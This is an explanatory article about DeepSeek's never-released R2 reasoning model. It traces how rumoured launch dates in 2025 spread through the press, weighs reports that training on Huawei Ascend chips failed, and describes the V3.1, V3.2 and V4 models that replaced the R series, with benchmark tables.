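# DeepSeek-R2 in 2025: predicted release dates, reported delays and the models released instead

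## What was DeepSeek-R2, and when was it supposed to arrive?

DeepSeek-R2 was the expected successor to DeepSeek-R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Over the following year, journalists, investors and anonymous posters predicted one launch date after another for R2. All of those dates passed, and by December 2026 DeepSeek had still not released a model called R2. It had instead released an update to R1 in May 2025, V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and V4 in April 2026.

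DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 and runs it. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015 and that trades using mathematical models, owns the company. The fund's profits paid for the hardware. High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, according to the Reuters article on which Dawn based *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). The second cluster held around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and was already running when the United States banned exports of that chip to China in 2022.

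### From V3 to R1

In early 2025 DeepSeek had two series of language models. The V series contained general models, which answer a question directly. The R series contained reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps takes extra computing power on every question, but it helps a great deal with mathematics and programming, where an early mistake can ruin the result.

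R1 was not a new model from the ground up. DeepSeek took the base version of V3, which it had released in December 2024, and trained it further with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, comparing a sum with the known answer or running a piece of code against tests. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to one problem. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. DeepSeek's method then scores every answer against its own group:

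advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, then the cycle repeats with a new problem. If all sixteen fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write out worked solutions. DeepSeek first used the method alone to train R1-Zero, a capable model that tended to mix languages in its reasoning. For R1, it added worked examples and further rounds of training to make the output readable.

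DeepSeek's low costs and prices frightened investors. The company claimed to have trained V3 with only $5.6 million of computing, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget", according to Fortune (2026). R1, released on 20 January 2025, then matched OpenAI's equivalent reasoning model. Shareholders had valued American technology companies on the assumption that good AI needs enormous spending on chips, and they now had a reason to doubt it. Technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value at one point, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by more than a sixth. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put DeepSeek's prices at 20 to 40 times lower than OpenAI's for comparable models, according to the Reuters article in Dawn.

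Markets later recovered, but after that January, anyone who knew the next R model's release date could have traded on that information. Much of the speculation about R2 spread through financial sites and investors' posts.

### The Reuters report of 25 February 2025

The May date comes from that same Reuters article. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told the agency that the company was speeding up the launch of R1's successor. Two of them said DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted it out as early as possible, but they gave no specifics. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees for the article, along with people from the hedge fund business, but did not say whether the three sources were among them. That matters a little, because a former employee may know less about the current plan than about an old one.

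Reuters cited the company itself as hoping that R2 would be better at coding and able to reason in languages beyond English, but quoted no spokesperson or document. DeepSeek's January paper on R1 had listed software engineering and handling languages other than Chinese and English among that model's weaknesses, to be fixed in later versions. The reported hopes may well come from that paper rather than from anyone working on R2.

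The sources had said that DeepSeek planned to release R2 in early May and wanted to release it sooner, but none of them had forecast a release. Retellings lost this distinction almost immediately. TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, wrote that the model was "now expected to launch sooner". The headline of Computing's *DeepSeek R2 expected to release before May* presented the wish as a forecast, though the article acknowledged that there was no firm date. Macao News' *DeepSeek is rushing to release its next AI model* (2025) said the model might launch within two months. The text of BGR's *DeepSeek Is Rushing To Get Its Next-Gen R2 Model Out Sooner* was more careful, noting that the sources had given no new date and that DeepSeek had not yet announced the model. By mid-March, Appuals' *DeepSeek Confirms R2 Won’t Launch on March 17* described R2 as "scheduled for a May release".

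The evidence for the May plan was two unnamed people, although half a dozen outlets appeared to agree about R2 that spring. TechNode, Computing, Macao News and BGR all credited Reuters, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* copied the agency's text nearly word for word.

### Rumours, a leak and some denials

Reports on 11 March gave a precise launch date for R2, 17 March. Li (2025), in *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week*, traced the date to the Chinese outlet Sina Technology, which had cited one source. The crypto exchange Binance (2025) carried a version from the news service PANews, which said R2 "has achieved breakthroughs" in programming, multilingual reasoning and accuracy at lower cost. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported two of these improvements as hopes.

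DeepSeek answered the same day. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025) quotes the statement that DeepSeek's account for business customers posted in user groups: "Clarification: The release of R2 is fake news." This is the clearest case of DeepSeek using the name R2, and it did so only in response to someone else's claim. DeepSeek denied the rumoured launch without confirming or denying that it was developing a model called R2.

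Six weeks later, supposed specifications began to circulate. The earliest time-stamped version is a Chinese post of 25 April 2025 under the name Chasing Trends Observer, whose profile read "Veteran Crypto Investor Watching from Afar". Brucethemoose, a user of the forum network Lemmy, posted a translation without naming the original site and called the rumour "probably total BS". According to the post, R2 would have 1.2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), against 671 billion in R1. It would be a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any piece of text, in this case 78 billion. Running it would cost 97.3% less per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The post also claimed that a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips had reached 82% utilisation and 91% of the efficiency of an equally large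 Nvidia A100 cluster. It promised fault detection in solar panels and chest X-ray readings more accurate than those of senior radiologists, which are unusual claims for a leak about a language model.

The numbers travelled anyway, and their supposed origin improved along the way:

- Zuhair, in *DeepSeek R2 AI Model Rumors Begin to Swirl Online*, credited Chinese media outlets and told readers to take the rumours with a grain of salt.
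- TechPowerUp credited a "well-known AI insider" on X, and presented the 97.3% as a saving in training costs that DeepSeek itself had claimed.
- Dolphin Research's *Is Deep Seek R2 coming?* (2025), an investors' note of 5 June, took the 1.2 trillion and 78 billion from a report by "MS", presumably the bank Morgan Stanley, which expected R2 soon.
- Gizmochina (2025) attributed the 1.2 trillion in August to "sources familiar with its development".

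Reports had thus attributed an anonymous crypto investor's figures to an insider, a bank and people close to the project, with no sign that anyone had checked them. The 97.3% figure offers a clue to their origin. Zuhair and Dolphin Research both add prices that are missing from the translated post: $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, which would make R2 about 99% cheaper. It charged $10 for GPT-4o, which would make the saving exactly 97.3%. *China’s DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast*, an article from India's Economic Times that Ammon News reprinted, also compares R2 with GPT-4o and expected the release "this week". It seems that somebody calculated the percentage from a price list and that the post of 25 April garbled an older text. No model that DeepSeek released in 2025 had 1.2 trillion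 parameters. V3.1, released in August, had about 685 billion.

By the end of May, DeepSeek had released R1-0528, an update to R1, but not R2. On 26 June the technology publication The Information reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek had not settled on a date because Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance. 段 (Duan), who summarised the report for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, attributed the May plan and the hopes for coding and other languages to the same two sources. Duan's wording on these points is so close to Reuters' in February that it may repeat the earlier report rather than independently confirm it. The reports of Liang's dissatisfaction and of worries about a shortage of Nvidia chips were new.

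The August rumour had the weakest source. On 13 August Gizmochina reported that R2 would launch between 15 and 30 August, based on an answer from DeepSeek's own chatbot. A chatbot has no access to its maker's release plans. It produces likely text from its training data and any web pages it retrieves, and by August the web was full of R2 predictions. Caixin Global (2025) had reported in February that false market rumours were entering the chatbot's answers and then spreading further because the chatbot had repeated them. Gizmochina linked the anticipation to a 20% jump in the shares of the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon. Within hours it reversed its report, citing a source close to DeepSeek.

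As with the rumours, the denial's sourcing changed from one report to another. TechNode (2025) attributed it to one person familiar with the company's plans and noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly. KrASIA's *DeepSeek says no R2 model yet* (2025) attributed it to the company itself. The same week, the Financial Times reported that failed training on Huawei chips had delayed R2.

After August, predictions began to drop the name R2. On 4 September, Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Preps AI Agent for End-2025 to Rival OpenAI* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter. Its opening paragraphs describe but don't name a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction from the user. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Reported to Launch AI Agent by Year-End* added that Liang was pushing for a fourth-quarter launch and called the model "seemingly" R1's successor. This prediction was more accurate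 than the others. On 1 December DeepSeek released V3.2, which Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025) described as having new capabilities for combining reasoning with autonomous actions.

In January 2026 the South China Morning Post still mentioned R2, but listed it after V4. Its article, which The Star reprinted as *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*, described speculation about delays to both models. DeepSeek declined to comment on reports that V4 would come out during the Lunar New Year holiday in February. By April, The Standard of Hong Kong was describing an industry that had been waiting weeks for V4.

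| Date of report | Outlet | Kind of source | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Reuters, in Dawn | Two unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek | Early May, sooner if possible | No R2; R1-0528 on 28 May |
| 11 March 2025 | Sina Technology, in Li | One unnamed source | 17 March | DeepSeek denied it the same day; no release |
| 25 April 2025 | Chinese post, translated by brucethemoose | Pseudonymous investor | "Imminent" | No release |
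| Undated, with the April figures | Economic Times, in Ammon News | Reports in Chinese media | "This week" | No release |
| 5 June 2025 | Dolphin Research | A report by "MS" | "Soon" | No release |
| 26 June 2025 | The Information, in 段 | Two unnamed people | None set | Correct |
| 13 August 2025 | Gizmochina | DeepSeek's chatbot | 15–30 August | Unnamed source denied it within hours; V3.1 came out instead |
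| 4 September 2025 | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | Agent model by the end of 2025 | V3.2 on 1 December, with agent features |
| January 2026 | South China Morning Post, in The Star | Unspecified reports | V4 at Lunar New Year; no date for R2 | V4 preview on 24 April 2026; no R2 |

### Did DeepSeek ever announce R2?

DeepSeek never published a launch date, specification or paper for a model called R2. Apart from the March denial, the closest it came to a public comment was in August 2025, when it released V3.1 and said R2 had no confirmed release date. TechNode (2025) reported that remark second-hand, citing the Chinese site iThome.

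After fake accounts and invented cryptocurrencies appeared in its name, DeepSeek said it would make announcements only through its official accounts on WeChat, X and Xiaohongshu, The Standard reported. It otherwise kept quiet, partly by temperament and partly, according to a person familiar with Chinese official thinking who spoke to Reuters, because Beijing had instructed it not to engage with the media without approval. Officials reportedly feared that too much hype would draw unnecessary attention. If so, the instruction worked badly, because without official word on R2, a single unnamed source or a chatbot's guess could lead to days of news coverage.

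DeepSeek probably worked in the first half of 2025 on a model that at least some insiders called R2. Sources who spoke to Reuters and The Information described it as a real project, and Liang's reported dissatisfaction with the model implies that some version had been built. This is hard to confirm because all the evidence comes from anonymous sources and outsiders have never been able to download or test the model.

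DeepSeek had not released R2 by December 2026. Its new general models all carried V numbers. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the official version of V4-Flash entered public testing on 31 July 2026, and V4.1-Flash followed in September. A search can still turn up a claim that R2 launched. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek R2 ships 32B model, rivals GPT-5 on reasoning at lower cost* credits the model with 32 billion parameters and a score of 92.7% on a mathematics competition, but Google's Gemini model generated that summary from a single post on the social network Mastodon.

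## Did failed training on Huawei chips cause the delay?

Failed training on Huawei chips probably caused part of the delay. On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, had failed, and had missed its planned May launch as a result. Both companies' actions since then are consistent with a failed attempt. The failure is a much weaker explanation for why R2 never came out at all, because DeepSeek trained and released several other models over the following year.

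### What the Financial Times reported

According to the newspaper, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend AI chips after the release of R1. DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2 on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with them on site, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. The newspaper also gave slow data labelling as a cause of the delay. Labelling means writing, sorting or grading the examples that a model learns from.

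All of these claims came from unnamed people. NTD's *DeepSeek Delays Model Release Due to Issues With Huawei Chips* (2025) attributes the account of official encouragement to three people familiar with the matter. Both NTD and The Decoder relied on the Financial Times for the report of the failed training run, which DeepSeek has never publicly confirmed.

The detail about Huawei's engineers probably comes from a single investigation, by the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, credited it to Reuters' sources, but Reuters' account matches the Financial Times report so closely that it was probably a summary, as news agencies often publish of other outlets' exclusives.

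Neither company has said which stage of training failed. In pre-training, a new model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then improves that base model with much less computing, which is how DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. If R2 needed a new base model, a failed pre-training run could have delayed it by months. If DeepSeek meant to build R2 on an existing base model, most of the work would have been generating and checking answers, which is close to inference and should have run better on Ascend chips.

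### Why training is harder than inference

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and all of them work on one calculation. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. The chips run a batch of text through the model, each handling its own share, and measure how wrong the model's predictions were.
2. They run the calculation backwards to work out how each parameter should change.
3. They send each other their partial results and add them up.
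4. They update the parameters, and only then can the next step begin.

Inference needs only the forward calculation in step 1 and doesn't measure errors. It is also easy to split up, because separate copies of the model can answer separate users.

Training is fragile because the chips have to work in step. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure every five hours on average. The run stops, engineers replace or bypass the faulty chip, and training restarts from the last saved copy of the model, losing any work done since. During inference, the same fault disables only one copy of the model. Some faults are worse because they don't stop the run. A chip makes a calculation error, which spreads to the rest of the cluster the next time the chips exchange results.

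Slow connections between chips slow down training even when nothing fails. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained the largest V4 model further on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Communication between chips took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Nearly half of that was spent combining partial results, and over a third was spent passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model. With the published settings the engineers started from, the model's own calculations used only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical computing power. The engineers eventually raised this to 34.22%, which cuts the time for the same job to about a third.

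Much of that work was rewriting software. Chips run small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. DeepSeek wrote its kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Ascend chips use Huawei's own platform, CANN, so engineers have to rewrite every specialised kernel before it will run on them. Training needs more kernels than inference because the backward calculation has its own. In the Shenzhen tests, one of the worst bottlenecks was the backward kernel for sparse attention, the method V4 uses to pick out the relevant parts of earlier text. The sparse attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, but the processing units they relied on were idle for roughly 90% of that time, mostly because the chips were busy moving data. SiliconANGLE reported that Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times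 in 2025 that Huawei's software had a reputation for being worse than Nvidia's.

Another problem in 2025 was that DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, a compact number format that saves memory and computing. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the Ascend 910C does not support FP8. DeepSeek could run finished models on the 910C by converting them to a different 8-bit format, but converting a model once is far easier than doing a whole training run in an unfamiliar format. Huawei's 950 series, which does support FP8, did not arrive until 2026. Even with those chips, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three Ascend 950DTs at inference but eight to ten at training.

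None of this makes training on Ascend impossible. Huawei has reported using about 30% of the chips' theoretical power when it trained its own Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 of them. In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without once having to return to an earlier saved copy. Cunningham thinks these were Ascend 910Bs or something similar, an older type than the 910C. The claim is at least arithmetically plausible. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

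6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that Meituan's cluster could do that in about 33 days. But LongCat's design seems to allow for the weaknesses of its chips, for example by shifting some work from calculation to memory. DeepSeek was moving to Ascend with software it had written for Nvidia, and it had less than four months between the release of R1 and early May, so a failure is easy to believe.

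### Liang's dissatisfaction, scarce H20s and a change of plan

In June, The Information reported that Liang was dissatisfied with R2. The article, headlined "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls", also discussed the H20, a reduced-performance chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export rules. Washington had tightened those rules in April 2025, and H20s had become scarce.

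Retellings disagree about whether the H20 shortage delayed R2. TechNode (2025) wrote that the restrictions had delayed it. Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) attributes the delay to Liang's dissatisfaction and describes the shortage as a problem for after the release, when customers might not have enough H20s to run R2. Reuters' version is more convincing because the H20 is slow at calculation but has plenty of fast memory, which suits inference, and TechNode itself reported that the shortage was already affecting people who ran R1.

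TechNode also wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s. That is more likely to be the company's entire stock, because DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, reports training on 2,048 chips. If DeepSeek had close to 50,000 chips, a shortage of new H20s would not have left it without any for training.

Liang's dissatisfaction with R2's performance fits well with failed training, since runs that keep breaking off leave less time for experiments and result in a worse model. But he could only be dissatisfied if there was an R2 to test, so DeepSeek had probably trained some version by late June, presumably on Nvidia chips. Failed runs on Huawei's Ascend chips may explain why that version was late, but not why Liang held it back.

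DeepSeek may also have changed its product plan and given up on a separate reasoning model. The trouble with Ascend could have prompted such a decision or had nothing to do with it. All five explanations are compatible, and more than one of them is probably true. DeepSeek's internal records could separate them:

| Explanation | What it would explain | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
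| Failed training on Ascend | The missed May date | Logs showing that failed runs used up most of the spring |
| Liang's dissatisfaction | Why DeepSeek held back a trained model | Test scores for R2 little better than those of R1 or its rivals |
| Shortage of H20s | A postponed launch of a finished model | Launch plans that moved with chip deliveries |
| Slow data labelling | Late post-training | Working chips that stood waiting for data |
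| Changed product plan | Why no R2 ever appeared | A decision to drop the R series, made before the chip problems began |

### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek's later choices of chips are the best available check on the Financial Times report. If Huawei's Ascend chips had been good enough for training in 2025, the company should have moved its most important work to them soon afterwards, but it apparently did not. Two weeks after the Financial Times story, Gülen (2025) reported in *DeepSeek shifts smaller AI to Huawei chips* that the company would use Huawei's chips for its smaller models.

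In December The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. An unnamed senior Trump administration official later said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Officials who enforce export controls have their own reasons to say this, but the claim is consistent with The Information's report.

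The public evidence about V4 is confusing, partly because "training" covers several stages of work. Before the launch, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to the model but withheld it from the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to two sources in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Chipmakers use such access to make a finished model run well on their products, so it is weak evidence of which chips trained the model. When the preview came out on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek did not disclose the training chips, according to the Reuters text in Aaj News' *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026). Hours later, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, Baptista reported for Reuters.

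Huawei did not specify which part of the training it meant. It could have meant pre-training, or only the generation of practice answers during post-training.

DeepSeek probably did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia hardware and used Ascend for lighter work, although the evidence in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is not proof. The company tested one method, which overlaps communication with calculation, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. It published only the CUDA version of the code. The paper's explanation of the backward calculation for sparse attention also refers to "SMs", the processing units inside Nvidia's chips.

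*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a team led by Huawei announced in June 2026 that it had post-trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The South China Morning Post treated this as a major advance, but Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, also noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Post-training on a modest Ascend cluster was still newsworthy more than a year after R2's planned launch, which makes DeepSeek's reported training failure in early 2025 more credible.

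### The leaked investor meeting

In spring 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours. A purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. The Low Down, a site run by the consultancy Momentum Works, translated some of the questions and answers and noted that Liang had not confirmed the recording. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek then suspended a second fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of the comments. That suggests at least some of the comments are genuine.

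The Low Down's selection does not mention R2, a failed training run or a delay in 2025, but it lends some support to the data-labelling explanation. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling and that the bottleneck was time, not money. But he also said that Chinese companies had only been doing this in earnest for about half a year, so the big effort began after R2 was due. DeepSeek may have been short of good data in early 2025 because it had not yet built up this capacity, or labelling may have become a serious constraint only later.

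According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it had sold to China's bigger internet companies. Liang reportedly said that those companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He reportedly added that DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. The remark about noncompliant chips fits the earlier report of smuggling.

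Liang equated the 16,000 chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's, a comparison Cunningham thinks is fair for inference but not for training. He estimates that the chips could handle all of DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. He thinks a company would need 50,000 to 100,000 such chips for most of a year to develop a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

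Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, and investors asked about this more than anything else. According to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expected the first deliveries of Huawei's training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. DeepSeek has been preparing the software. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its low-level programming tools. Early in December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

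TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek will use Ascend for its next generation of models. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes this as a possible extension of the partnership from inference to full training, which suggests that DeepSeek had not already trained a flagship model on Ascend. For V5, the company would have chips that support FP8 and software rewritten for them. It had neither in early 2025, so even a successful V5 run would not show that R2 could have been trained the same way.

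## Was R2 released under another name?

DeepSeek probably did not release R2 under another name, although it did replace R1. From August 2025, anyone who asked for the company's reasoning model got V3.1, a general model that could also reason. V3.1 would count as R2 if the name simply meant the next model to do R1's job, which V3.2 later did much better. If the name meant a new generation, no model qualified until V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek has never said that any of these models was R2.

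### The releases from R1 to V4

Software developers use DeepSeek's models through an application programming interface (API), sending a text and the name of the model that should answer it. From January 2025 DeepSeek offered two main names, `deepseek-chat` for direct answers and `deepseek-reasoner` for answers that follow written reasoning. DeepSeek changed the models behind these names without changing the names themselves, and its change log records every switch.

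| Date | Release | What changed | Model behind `deepseek-reasoner` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek added a reasoning model to its API | R1 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | The general model got better at mathematics, coding and Chinese writing | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | R1 reasoned better and invented fewer facts | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model could answer directly or reason first | V3.1, thinking mode |
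| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | The model mixed Chinese and English less often and did better at coding and search tasks | V3.1-Terminus, thinking mode |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Sparse attention made long texts cheaper to process | V3.2-Exp, thinking mode |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | V3.2 could reason while using tools; Speciale reasoned at greater length | V3.2, thinking mode |
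| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | DeepSeek introduced a new architecture in two sizes | V4-Flash, thinking mode |

The R series ended in practice on 21 August 2025, when DeepSeek moved `deepseek-reasoner` to a V model and never moved it back. The R1 label also disappeared from DeepSeek's chatbot, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek launches upgraded AI system with stronger agent capability*, and observers debated whether the company had postponed R2 or abandoned it. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would retire both old API names on 24 July. Reasoning is now a setting on each request, on by default with three levels of effort, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

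DeepSeek had merged two product lines this way before, in September 2024, when it combined its chat and coding models into V2.5. It kept the name `deepseek-coder` working so that customers' programs would not break. The change log lists no separate coding model after that.

This precedent makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek dropped the R series on purpose, but it also limits what can be inferred from the API name. The name `deepseek-reasoner` shows only which model replaced R1. Customers would have seen the same API whether DeepSeek developed that model as R2 and renamed it, or shelved R2 and used V3.1 instead.

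### How one model replaced two

V3.1 is a hybrid model that uses the same parameters to reason step by step or answer directly, depending on a single marker at the end of the prompt. If the software adds a marker that opens a reasoning passage, the model writes out its steps, as R1 did. If the software adds the marker that closes such a passage, the model answers directly because it has learned that an answer follows that marker.

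This works only if the training covers both kinds of answer. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, and each learned to give both kinds. The specialists then generated examples to train the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's technical report, these examples brought the final model almost level with the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

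With separate series, DeepSeek had to train and run both V3 and R1, and improvements to one did not automatically carry over to the other. For example, V3-0324 raised the general model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 39.6% to 59.4%, but R1 users did not benefit until DeepSeek updated R1 separately. A hybrid lets the company improve one model and use any of its servers for either kind of request. This gives a company short of chips a good reason not to launch a separate R2.

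V3.1 was only a partial merger, however. DeepSeek's notes describe general tool use only in non-thinking mode, with a special format for web searches in thinking mode. The model's largest coding gain therefore came without reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, V3.1 scored 66.0% in non-thinking mode, against 44.6% for R1-0528.

V3.2 was DeepSeek's first model to build reasoning into tool use, according to DeepSeek (2025). R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived, so a model using the same method would have to think through the whole problem again after every search or code test. V3.2 keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls and discards it only when the user sends a new message.

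Raschka notes in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the team behind Qwen3, another open model, started with a hybrid but later split it in two, because separate models were easier to develop and performed better. Raschka suspected that DeepSeek might still be working on a dedicated R2, but the company had not released one by December 2026, and V4 is also a hybrid.

### How much better were the new models?

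DeepSeek tested most of its reasoning models on the same three benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions at postgraduate level, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from experts in many subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt without tools. The Humanity's Last Exam scores cover text questions only.

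| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 70.0 | 71.5 | 8.5 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 87.5 | 81.0 | 17.7 |
| V3.1, thinking (August 2025) | 88.4 | 80.1 | 15.9 |
| V3.2, thinking (December 2025) | 93.1 | 82.4 | 25.1 |
| V3.2-Speciale (December 2025) | 96.0 | 85.7 | 30.6 |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | – | 90.9 | 39.1 |

R1-0528 made the biggest jump of 2025 on the first two tests, though DeepSeek called it a minor upgrade. The rise on AIME is about five more correct answers out of 30. The research group Epoch AI measured a smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, from 72% to 76%.

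Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek 3.1*, cites Drew Breunig's observation that V3.1 scored about the same as R1-0528 while using 25–50% fewer tokens. This suggests that V3.1, at least when it reasons, improves on R1-0528 more in efficiency than in capability.

### What was new in V3.2

V3.2 made long reasoning cheaper through sparse attention. A language model normally compares each new token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. V3.2 first runs a small, fast component called an indexer, which gives every earlier token a score:

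score = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here k is a list of numbers that describes the earlier token, and each qⱼ describes a feature that might make an earlier token relevant to the new one. Their product is large when the two match. The indexer drops negative products, weights the rest by wⱼ and adds them up to get the earlier token's score. The model then applies full attention to only the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. At V3.2's limit of about 131,000 tokens, that is one token in 64. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but its calculations are much simpler.

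DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.1-Terminus, a finished model. It first froze the model and trained the indexer to imitate its attention, then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. The first version, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, so the gain at that stage was lower cost.

The better scores in December came from more reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. According to Digital Watch, R1's training cost less than $300,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek claimed for V3. By this rough measure, V3.2 got at least twice as much post-training as R1, relative to the cost of the base model.

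The method is derived from R1's, but it no longer divides by the standard deviation when scoring answers. If four of sixteen answers are correct, each correct answer now scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

DeepSeek also applied the method to practical tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In one example, the model must search through many possible plans for a three-day trip that doesn't repeat a city, hotel or restaurant and stays within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A short program can check the result. The company assembled about 85,000 tasks for coding, searching and other work with tools.

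DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning problems and reduced the penalty for long answers. The model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. It also scored 102 out of 126 on the problems of China's mathematics olympiad, again enough for gold. These were among the best results of any model in December 2025, but Speciale needed long answers to achieve them. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, it used 77,000 tokens per answer, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro used 22,000 and got a slightly higher rating. DeepSeek offered Speciale through an API address that expired after two weeks.

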